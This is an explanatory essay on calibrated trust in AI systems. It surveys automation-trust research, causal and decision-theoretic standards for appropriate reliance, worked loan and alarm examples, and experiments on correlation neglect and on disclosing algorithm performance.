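# Calibrated trust in AI systems: when human reliance should follow actual performance

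## What calibrated trust means and how to test for it

Calibrated trust in an AI system matches how well the system performs and changes when its performance changes. A radiologist whose software reads one kind of scan well and another badly has calibrated trust if she relies on it for the first kind and checks it closely on the second. The idea comes from research on autopilots, alarms and plant control rooms. Researchers in human-computer interaction have since applied it to AI systems that advise doctors, judges and loan officers. Much of their work examines whether learning more about a system (its accuracy, its confidence in an answer, its reasons) helps people judge when it is right or only makes them trust it more.

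### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that a system will do what is needed when they depend on it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness consists of the system's properties that would justify trust, above all its actual performance on the task.

Trust, reliance and actual performance can differ, as they do with a navigation app. One driver trusts the app but doesn't rely on it to get to work, because she prefers the road along the river. Another doesn't trust it but follows every turn when lost at night in a strange town, having nothing better to go on. Neither driver's trust or reliance affects whether the map is up to date, and a new one-way system could make the app worse overnight without either of them noticing.

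Trust and reliance can also differ at work. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives another reason in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): operators may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves correct. Such operators might report little trust in a survey yet accept nearly every output.

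Reliance is appropriate when relying on the system is the better choice given what the person can know. Much of the literature uses a stricter definition, under which people should follow the advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. That definition is convenient for scoring experiments but unreasonable to demand of a person, because anyone who could always meet it would not need the advice. A driver who follows a generally reliable navigation app into a street that closed ten minutes ago has relied on it appropriately, even though the advice was wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance mean relying more or less than is appropriate in this sense, which decision theory can define precisely.

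### From autopilots to AI advice

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the study of calibrated trust to the 1980s. Interest in computer decision aids surged early in that decade, and early studies found that users followed the aids' advice even when it was plainly wrong. In 1987, Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines might be calibrated. Mehrotra and colleagues also find that the field still has no single definition of appropriate trust.

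The usual terms for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people left to supervise it. Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which they attributed to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a real fault, and the alarm goes off wrongly in only 5% of the others. There will still be about fifty false alarms for every real fault. A crew that learns to ignore such an alarm is judging it reasonably, and the mistake lies with whoever set the threshold.

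Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explained that people misuse automation when they trust it beyond its capabilities and disuse it, or leave it unused, when they trust it too little. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. To illustrate disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

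Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's overall trust in a system and the system's overall capability. They thought this was not enough, so they added resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates better automation from worse. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, whatever her average level of trust. Specificity means that trust should attach to particular functions and follow changes over time and between situations. Applied to individual answers, these criteria amount to discrimination, the ability to tell when advice is probably right and when it is probably wrong. Most of the experiments on AI advice study this ability.

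Being suspicious of automation doesn't necessarily make a person's trust well calibrated. Lee and See's review describes a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures under one condition, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust in both directions.

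Psychologists have named two tendencies that lead people to trust automated systems too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and overlook evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the system missed it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly at every level of experience. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People don't show it consistently, and in some experiments they prefer the algorithm.

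*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) connects automation bias with over-reliance and algorithm aversion with under-reliance. The connection is loose because the biases describe people, while the harm also depends on the system. Even a user with strong automation bias will rarely follow a wrong answer if the system is almost always right.

### Why calibration is a safety goal

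Lawmakers and companies often put a person at the end of an automated process to catch its mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this job as a problem of signal detection, the psychological study of how people distinguish a signal from noise, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. An overseer who never doubts the system will miss every such output, while one who doubts everything will catch them all but also discard the good outputs, which makes the system useless. Oversight works only if the overseer doubts the system at the right moments, and the EDPS accordingly warns that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes.

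People with well-placed doubts also need the authority to act on them. When the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied, so even perfectly calibrated trust among its members would have made no difference.

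Too little trust in machines has also contributed to failures, so the history of automation does not support simply trusting them less. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a train accident in Baltimore that operators contributed to by putting too little trust in the information from their control systems. The paper mills lost money, though no lives, for the same reason.

The AI developer Anthropic, in its published constitution for its Claude models, describes a healthy state of affairs as one in which human trust in AIs is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". It compares this to the way people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking each claim. Calibrated trust requires that a user's trust would weaken if the source got worse. It does not require the user to verify every answer, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

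### A causal test

That last condition can be tested by experiment. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term "contract" for what a person trusts a system to do, such as predict correctly or not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

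Their example of another source of trust is a polished interface. A well-funded project tends to have both a good model and a polished interface, so the two often appear together even though neither causes the other. If a user's trust comes from the interface, it would stay the same even if someone secretly ruined the model's predictions. They cite research in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

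To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure people's trust in a system, change how trustworthy the system really is, and then measure trust again. They can change the system by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. On this account, distrust can also be warranted, and a responsible developer should want people to distrust a system that cannot keep its contract.

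The causal definition covers a case that simply comparing levels of trust and performance would miss. A user who trusts an excellent system because of its charming interface has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason, which does no harm until the next version is worse. A user whose confidence rises and falls with the system's accuracy, but always sits twenty points above it, passes the causal test despite trusting the system too much. Jacovi and Miller treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as near-synonyms, but it is better to separate them and require both. Trust can only follow changes that people are able to notice, so a null result may reflect blind trust or may mean that the experimenters gave participants no way to see the change.

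Jacovi and Miller also insist that the person must have something to lose. If participants already know the answer or do not care about it, asking whether they trust the AI measures nothing. They looked at seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for trust to be involved.

### Telling calibration from persuasion

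Persuasion here means raising trust or reliance regardless of whether the system is right. It can look much like calibration if you look only at the final results, as some arithmetic shows.

In a task with two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer from the AI gives the right one. Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 cases. If users follow 60% of its right answers, they get 42 of those cases correct. If they follow 30% of its 30 wrong answers, they reject the other 21 and get those correct too, for a total score of 63.

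Suppose a new screen feature, such as a reassuring explanation beside each answer, makes users 15 percentage points more likely to follow the AI whatever it advises. The score rises to 69. If a different feature instead raises the first rate to 75% and cuts the second to 15%, the score rises to 78. The table also shows the same changes for an AI that is right on only 40 cases.

| AI right on | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Answers followed in all | Score |
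|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60% | 30% | 51 | 63 |
| 70 | 75% | 45% | 66 | 69 |
| 70 | 75% | 15% | 57 | 78 |
| 40 | 60% | 30% | 42 | 66 |
| 40 | 75% | 45% | 57 | 63 |
| 40 | 75% | 15% | 39 | 81 |

With the weaker AI, the reassuring feature lowers the score from 66 to 63, even though users behave exactly as they did with the stronger one. The feature that improved discrimination raises the score with either AI.

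Let *p* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, *a* the share of its right answers that users follow, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that they follow. The score, as a fraction, is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Raising both *a* and *b* by *d* changes the score by *d*(2*p* − 1), so the score rises if the AI is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time. In the examples above, 15 points times 0.4 gives the 6, and 15 times −0.2 gives the −3. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same slope for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, though they consider only AI that does better than chance.

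The reassuring feature hardly changes users' discrimination. The gap between the two rates is 30 points both before and after the feature is added. Signal detection theory has a more careful measure, *d*′, which expresses the gap in units of standard deviation. The reassuring feature raises *d*′ only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the discriminating feature raises it to 1.71.

The rise in score from 63 to 69 is sometimes enough to justify the reassuring feature, whatever its psychological effects. But users now follow 13.5 wrong answers on average, up from 9, and these are the errors the person was there to stop. The score doesn't show this because it counts every mistake equally. If following a wrong answer does more than about two and a third times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reassuring feature is harmful overall, even with the better AI. A ratio of that size would not be surprising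 in medicine or policing. The score of 69 is also still below the 70 that the AI would have scored unsupervised. Only the discriminating feature achieves complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues construct an even starker pair of examples. An AI is right 70% of the time, and users begin by following half its advice at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One kind of explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, including all the wrong advice. Both groups are right 60% of the time, so the two explanations would appear equally effective in a study that reported only accuracy.

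So when the AI is good, better average results are not evidence of better calibration. Acceptance rates alone are not enough to show it either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one criterion for excessive reliance. Users of the reassuring feature accept 66 answers from an AI that is right on 70, so they do not count as over-reliant by this criterion, even though they accept nearly half of the AI's mistakes.

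### What to ask of the evidence

A study can therefore show that a measure calibrates trust only if performance varied between systems, between versions of one system, or between one system's individual answers. If every participant used the same system at the same level of accuracy, and the researchers did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, nobody can tell whether trust followed performance or just went up.

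One way to judge a study of calibrated trust is to check whether it measured behaviour. Questionnaires are cheap, but Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People who say they would rely on an AI may not do so. Behaviour can mislead too, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. Some experimenters therefore record a person's decision before showing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when the decision and the advice differ. A person who was right at first can keep that answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept the AI's correction or reject it. The drawbacks of this method are that people may cling to their first answer and that, outside the laboratory, they seldom write one down.

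Whether reliance on wrong answers fell is the hardest of the three tests to satisfy. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively; they excluded others that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Among the studies they kept, an intervention improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Reliance on right answers has to be checked too, because general suspicion of the AI will lower both. If each rate falls by 15 points in the 70-case example, users follow only 15% of the AI's mistakes, as few as with the discriminating feature, but their score drops from 63 to 57.

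## A standard of appropriate reliance from decision theory

Experimenters still commonly judge reliance by whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used this rule in its plain form, and 13 measured over-reliance as agreement with wrong advice. Following the rule requires knowledge people could not have had, and applying it can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same team. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a standard that avoids both faults, but only for problems that have first been defined precisely.

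### Judging reliance by hindsight

Suppose two people with identical finances apply to a bank for loans, and an AI predicts that both will repay. The loan officer approves both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual rule, which depends on whether the AI's prediction was correct, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, although nothing distinguished the two applications. The example is adapted from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023).

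Fok and Weld propose judging a person's strategy instead of the outcome, by asking whether she had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. The answer depends on what she knows. A camera's automatic exposure usually works, so a beginner is right to leave it on. An experienced photographer knows that it errs in snow and overrides it there. Both rely on the camera appropriately, but only the experienced photographer can get better pictures than the camera would on its own. Someone who considers only the AI's overall record will either always follow it or never follow it, so she cannot do better than the more accurate of herself and the AI.

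Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a contradiction in the usual rule. In an invented example, a person working alone gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, an AI gets 80, and the person with the AI's advice gets 72. The team did worse than the AI alone, so the person apparently relied on it too little. But if 16 of her 28 mistakes came from accepting a wrong answer and 12 from rejecting a right one, most of them count as over-reliance, which suggests she relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues cite three experiments in which the team did worse than the AI, yet most of the loss came from accepting its wrong advice.

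The verdicts conflict because the rule doesn't separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. The rule also treats all mistakes alike, so ignoring an AI that was slightly more likely to be right than she was counts as much as ignoring one that was far more likely to be right.

Researchers have not agreed on names for the possible results. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes. When someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, this is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

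### How often to follow the AI, and when

In Guo and colleagues' framework, a human recommender and an AI recommender each give an answer, and a decision-maker who sees both answers and the details of the case picks between them. In most experiments the human recommender and the decision-maker are the same person, who answers once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. A scoring rule then scores the final choice against the truth.

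The reliance level, *γ*, is the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's answer when the two answers differ:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

Cases on which they agree drop out, because nobody can tell whom the decision-maker relied on there.

The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the best score open to someone who must choose one source and stick to it:

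*R*₀ = max(average score of the person's answers, average score of the AI's answers)

The rational benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker. For each case she takes everything on view (call it *v*: the details and both answers), works out by Bayes' rule which answer has the better prospects, and picks that one:

*R* = average over *v* of max(expected score of the person's answer given *v*, expected score of the AI's answer given *v*)

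This ideal decision-maker will sometimes follow a wrong answer because the odds favoured it. Her reliance level is appropriate by definition, so a person who follows the AI more often than she does over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies. The difference Δ = *R* − *R*₀ is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of using the better one throughout.

A real person's score, *B*, will normally fall short of *R*. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate one more figure, *R*ᵐ(*γ*), which is the best score anyone could reach at that person's own reliance level. To reach it she would spend her quota of trust on the cases where the AI's advantage is greatest. The shortfall then splits in two:

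reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ(*γ*)) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ(*γ*) − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. When the two add up to 1, the person has gained nothing from combining their own judgment with the AI's and would have done equally well using the better of the two on every case.

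### A hundred disagreements

A loan officer and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 applicants will repay or default, so exactly one of them is right in each case. The AI is right for 80% of the 60 applicants with salaried jobs and 30% of the 40 who are self-employed. Each correct decision earns a point.

If the officer always follows the AI, she can expect 48 points from the salaried applicants and 12 from the self-employed, for a total of 60. If she always follows her own view, she can expect the other 40. The baseline is the higher of these totals, 60. Her best strategy is to follow the AI on salaried applicants and her own view on the self-employed, which earns 48 + 28 = 76 points at a reliance level of 60%. Combining the two can therefore gain her at most 16 points over the baseline.

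Even with a score of 76, she will have accepted 12 wrong answers and rejected 12 right ones. By the usual rule, she both over-relied and under-relied on the AI, even though nobody with her information could have done better.

| Whose advice the officer takes | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's on all 60 salaried applicants, her own on the rest | 60% | 76 | 0 | 0 |
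| The AI's on a random 60 applicants | 60% | 52 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The AI's on all 60 salaried and 30 self-employed | 90% | 64 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The AI's on 40 salaried applicants only | 40% | 64 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The AI's on 48 salaried and 12 self-employed | 60% | 64 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The AI's on everyone | 100% | 60 | 1 | 0 |

An officer who follows the AI on a random 60% of applicants has the appropriate level of reliance but scores 52. One who follows it on every salaried applicant and on 30 of the self-employed relies on it far too much but scores 64. So a person can have the right overall level of trust and still do worse than someone who over-relies. If an officer cannot tell which applicants the AI handles well, her best policy is to follow it every time, because it is right in 60 of the disagreements and she is right in 40. Training that cut her reliance from 100% to the appropriate 60%, without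 teaching her anything about salaried and self-employed applicants, would lower her score from 60 to 52. She might even pass the causal test of warranted trust, by relying less on the AI whenever it got worse, and still follow it in the wrong cases.

Three officers in the table score 64 but need different help. The one who follows the AI on 90 applicants should learn that it is less reliable for the self-employed. The one who follows it on 40 should learn to trust it with every salaried applicant. The one who follows it on 48 salaried and 12 self-employed applicants relies on it the right number of times, but should follow it on more salaried applicants and fewer self-employed ones.

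The distance between actual and appropriate reliance is a poor measure of how many points an officer loses. She loses 12 points if she follows the AI 20 times fewer than she should, and also if she follows it 30 times more than she should. On average, she loses 0.6 of a point for each salaried applicant on whom she ignores the AI and 0.4 for each self-employed applicant on whom she follows it. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance loss in points scored, not in percentage points of reliance.

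### Earlier experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed data from three well-known experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with various kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from also knowing the participants' opinions. Hardly anyone could have outperformed the AI, and Guo and colleagues judge the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

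Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw a heatmap of the words behind the AI's answer with others who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was about the same in both groups, but discrimination loss was lower among those who saw the accuracy. They suggest that participants learned something from the accuracy figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which a heatmap doesn't show. This is a guess, and it is slightly puzzling because the figure was the same for every review. It could help people tell cases apart only if they combined it with something else, such as their own sense of which reviews they had found hard.

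Bansal and colleagues tested explanations for an AI's answers to law-school admission questions, and suspected that the explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's trust in general would therefore have improved their performance by almost nothing. The human-AI team did beat the baseline, as Bansal and colleagues reported, but it captured only a small part of the possible gain.

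In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who had predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely. Predicting first seems to have changed how much people trusted the AI without helping them see when it was right.

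In all three reanalyses, the benchmark is hard to calculate because it depends on how likely the AI was to be right on each case. When every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, the data show only whether the AI was right that once. The main estimates treat each outcome as something an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen. In the loan example, this would put the benchmark at 100 instead of 76, and an officer who scored 76, the best possible without hindsight, would appear to have a discrimination loss of 0.6. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives only an upper bound. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower one, and their conclusions held. Still, the reported gap between people and the benchmark is best read as a maximum.

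The framework also does not fit tasks such as estimating a price, where a person can choose a figure between her own and the AI's. It does not distinguish whether discrimination loss comes from misjudging the AI or misjudging oneself, although the two call for different remedies.

### When the AI knows what the person already knows

Someone reads in the paper that it will rain, hears the same on the radio, and becomes twice as sure, though both reports come from one weather service. Economists call this correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how it affects people who take advice from an AI. The person in this model adds the AI's evidence to her own, whereas the decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' work picks one answer or the other.

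Let *ℓ*ₕ be the strength of her evidence for one answer over the other, measured in log-odds, and *ℓ*ₐ the strength of the AI's. Overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. A person who neglects the overlap completely decides by the sign of

*ℓ*ₕ + *βℓ*ₐ

where *β* is her trust in the AI. With *β* = 1 she gives its evidence full weight, as though all of it were news to her. An ideally rational person would adjust both weights for the overlap, and advice would never make her less accurate on average.

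Each source also has a capability, *τ*, which fixes how often it is right by itself: the probability is Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy of the person who neglects overlap is Φ(*r*), with

*r* = (*τ*ₕ + *βτ*ₐ) / √(2(*τ*ₕ + *β*²*τ*ₐ + 2*βλτ*ₐ))

The last term under the root is the penalty for double-counting. It grows with overlap and with trust.

Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone (*τ*ₕ = 1), already has 90% of the AI's evidence, and gives the AI full weight. With a useless AI, she stays at 76%. As the AI improves until it is right 65% of the time, her accuracy falls to about 75%. She returns to 76% only when the AI alone is right about 74% of the time. Once the AI is right more than about 77% of the time, it does better alone than she does with its help. The loss from a mediocre AI is under one percentage point here, but it would be nearly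 three if she gave the AI's evidence double weight.

Kong and colleagues map where each arrangement is most accurate. The person alone does best when the AI is weak and overlap is high, the AI alone does best when the AI is strong, and the two together do best in between, in a band that narrows as overlap grows. Advice can do harm in this way only if *λ* > 1 − *β*/2. That means an overlap of more than half for someone who trusts the AI fully, and more than three quarters for someone who gives it half weight. Distrust therefore protects people against double-counting, but it also wastes more of what a strong AI has to offer.

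It follows that the AI's accuracy does not settle how much to trust it. For a person who neglects overlap, Kong and colleagues' formulas imply that the most accurate weight is

*β* = *τ*ₕ(1 − *λ*) / (*τ*ₕ − *λτ*ₐ)

Suppose a person is right 76% of the time and the AI 69%. If they share no evidence, she should give the AI full weight. If she already has half of the AI's evidence, the best weight is 0.67, and if she has 90% of it, 0.18. The AI is equally accurate in all three cases, so she could not tell which case she was in from a label stating its accuracy.

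Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and answered again. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that Kong and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%, compared with 85.1% for workers who used it. The scores for Llama alone and for workers who used it were too close to tell apart.

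The estimated trust weight was 0.285, little more than a quarter of the optimal weight in the model. Even at that weight, an AI that is 99% reliable on a question outweighs the opinion of anyone less than about 79% sure of her own answer. Workers did follow GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that always chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Unlike the rule, the real workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

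ChatBench is poorly suited to detecting harm from double-counting because the estimated overlap was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It reached about 0.2 in mathematics and was close to zero in moral reasoning. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap entirely, but do not show how much they allowed for it. The prediction that a better AI can make people perform worse remains theoretical.

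Judged by what the workers could know, the low trust weight of 0.285 may be partly under-reliance and partly a sensible reaction to missing information. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right, but the workers saw only one response. They could not know that GPT-4o nearly always got a particular physics question right, so some of their caution was reasonable.

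### Giving people enough to go on

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers may call people's decisions biased only if the participants had enough information for a rational agent to work out the best decision. Suppose someone takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. Her decision is a mistake if, given the forecast and how much she minds getting wet or carrying the umbrella, she would have done better on average to leave it at home, whether or not it rains that day. To judge her decision, a researcher must have told her beforehand how forecasts relate to the weather and how the experiment scores her choices.

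In one of their examples, a traveller decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. If she books, she gains 0.5 when the flight is on time and loses 1 when it is late. If she doesn't book, she loses 0.5 when it is on time and gains 0.8 when it is late. With these payoffs, she should not book whenever the chance of delay is above about 36%. She should therefore heed a warning that is wrong three times in five, because it still means a 40% chance of delay. An experimenter who counted each false alarm she heeded as over-reliance would be penalising her for making the best decision.

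Base rates matter just as much. Suppose an AI correctly flags 80% of late flights and correctly clears 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its warnings are right 80% of the time. If one flight in ten is late, they are right only 31% of the time. Participants who know only that the AI is "80% accurate" cannot tell which case applies. If they follow its wrong warnings more often than the researcher considers appropriate, they may have assumed a higher rate of delays than the researcher did.

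Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Researchers gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in only 10 of those 39, and in three of the 10 they did so only in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, researchers paid participants by one scoring rule and judged them by another. A flat fee, for example, gives participants no reason to prefer one kind of error to the other.

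These experiments can still show whether an AI's advice helps. If people chosen at random to receive the advice score higher than people without it, the advice raised their scores, whatever they knew about the task. But the researchers cannot say that the participants relied on it badly. When a problem is fully specified, researchers can ask whether a person started from the wrong base rates, misread the display, drew the wrong conclusion from it, or chose badly despite having the right beliefs. Much of the research on over-reliance and under-reliance was not designed to answer such questions.

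### Questions without a settled answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that the more clearly researchers define the problem, the less it resembles the decisions people bring to AI. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the AI matched its performance perfectly, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

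The objection rests on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, even if the probabilities are not. In a large world, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown or cannot be known. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense only in small worlds, because it requires a right answer to check the AI against and goals that stay fixed, whereas talking to an AI may change what a person wants. They add that it reduces the person's decision to whether to trust the AI, when the hard part may have been working out what the choice was about. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works well because, and only when, someone has already defined the decision problem.

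Decision theory can answer part of this objection. The hiker's AI answered a question about distance, and she used the answer to settle a question about safety. Lee and See's requirement that trust be tied to particular functions addresses that mistake, and a scoring rule that counted injuries as well as minutes would have revealed it. Benk and Sokol also want to judge a decision by how the person arrived at it rather than in hindsight, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

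The remaining case is one where the person's goals are unsettled or change as she takes advice. Hullman and colleagues would reply that researchers who cannot say what a good decision is cannot say that people made bad ones. Those researchers can still study how people decide and what they value, but such work is descriptive. They also should not assume that varied answers to a vague question reflect varied values, since some of the variation comes from people guessing differently at what the experimenter meant. This seems right as far as it goes, and Benk and Sokol do not really dispute it, but they object that it leaves the most interesting decisions outside the theory.

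Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, ran an experiment on such decisions. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK eight everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay in and prepare a presentation for work. They had measured each person's values with a questionnaire, and used the answers to work out which option those values favoured. Three AI advisors then replied to every dilemma. The first recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's own values. The second recommended the same option but appealed to the competing value. For instance, it told someone who put friendship first that going to the party would be good for her reputation. The third recommended the opposite option but appealed to the person's own values, telling the same person that staying at home would protect the friendship in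 the long run because she would not be overstretching herself.

When participants were asked which advisor they would consult on a similar decision, 40% of their choices were for the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, 31% for the one that agreed with them on both, and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. If the option participants favoured were scored as the correct answer, the most popular advisor would have been wrong on all eight dilemmas. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative explained in terms they care about. If so, part of the value of the advice is that it can change their minds, and a score that treats their initial preference as correct cannot measure that.

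This supports Benk and Sokol, but not very strongly. Park and colleagues recorded which advisor people preferred, but did not test whether the advice changed anyone's decision or left them better off. The "favoured" option came from a questionnaire and may not have been the one a participant would have chosen. The preference also faded when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. For those tasks, preferences shifted towards the advisor that shared both their values and their decisions, but no advisor had a reliable lead.

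Participants could also turn down all three advisors in those tasks, and did so 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so subject matter does not explain the difference between them. Decision theory can justify that difference even without known correct answers, because a person can still reject advice after asking for it, while one who lets an AI act bears the consequences. Delegation also produces results that can be checked. The person can say afterwards whether she would have sent that reply or turned down that candidate, and a researcher could compare her willingness to delegate with how often she approved of the results. Park and colleagues' participants never saw the advisors carry out the new tasks, so their refusals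 show caution about handing over control but not whether that caution was justified.

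## Telling people how well an algorithm performs

Telling people how often an algorithm is right has had mixed results in helping them rely on it appropriately. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people discounted an algorithm they knew to be superior, and others in which the same knowledge made them value it more. Some of the confusion arises because researchers measured different things. People who learn that an algorithm performs well may report more trust in it without choosing it, and they may choose it without being able to tell when it will help them.

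### Higher trust, same choice

In *Trusting algorithms*, Liang and Newell (2022) ran three experiments in which people compared an algorithm with a human expert at tasks such as driving a car. They gave participants explanations and information about how the algorithm's performance compared with the expert's. They measured how much participants trusted the algorithm relative to the expert, and which they would prefer for the task. Explanations and performance comparisons both raised trust in the algorithm, but participants switched their preference from the human to the algorithm in only 414 of 1,800 responses (23%).

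A longer 2024 version of the work has four experiments and adds information about the algorithm's shortcomings. Trust fell when participants learned of them, and the researchers were then able to restore it. Even so, few participants changed their minds about whom they preferred for each task.

Trust in an algorithm can rise considerably without changing what people choose. Someone whose trust in a self-driving car rises from 2 to 5 out of ten will still choose a human driver they rate at 7. People may therefore have used the information even if their preferences barely changed. The rise in trust does not show that they used it well, since people who respond to any favourable remark about an algorithm would give the same ratings. The fall in trust after bad news is better evidence, because it shows that trust could move in both directions.

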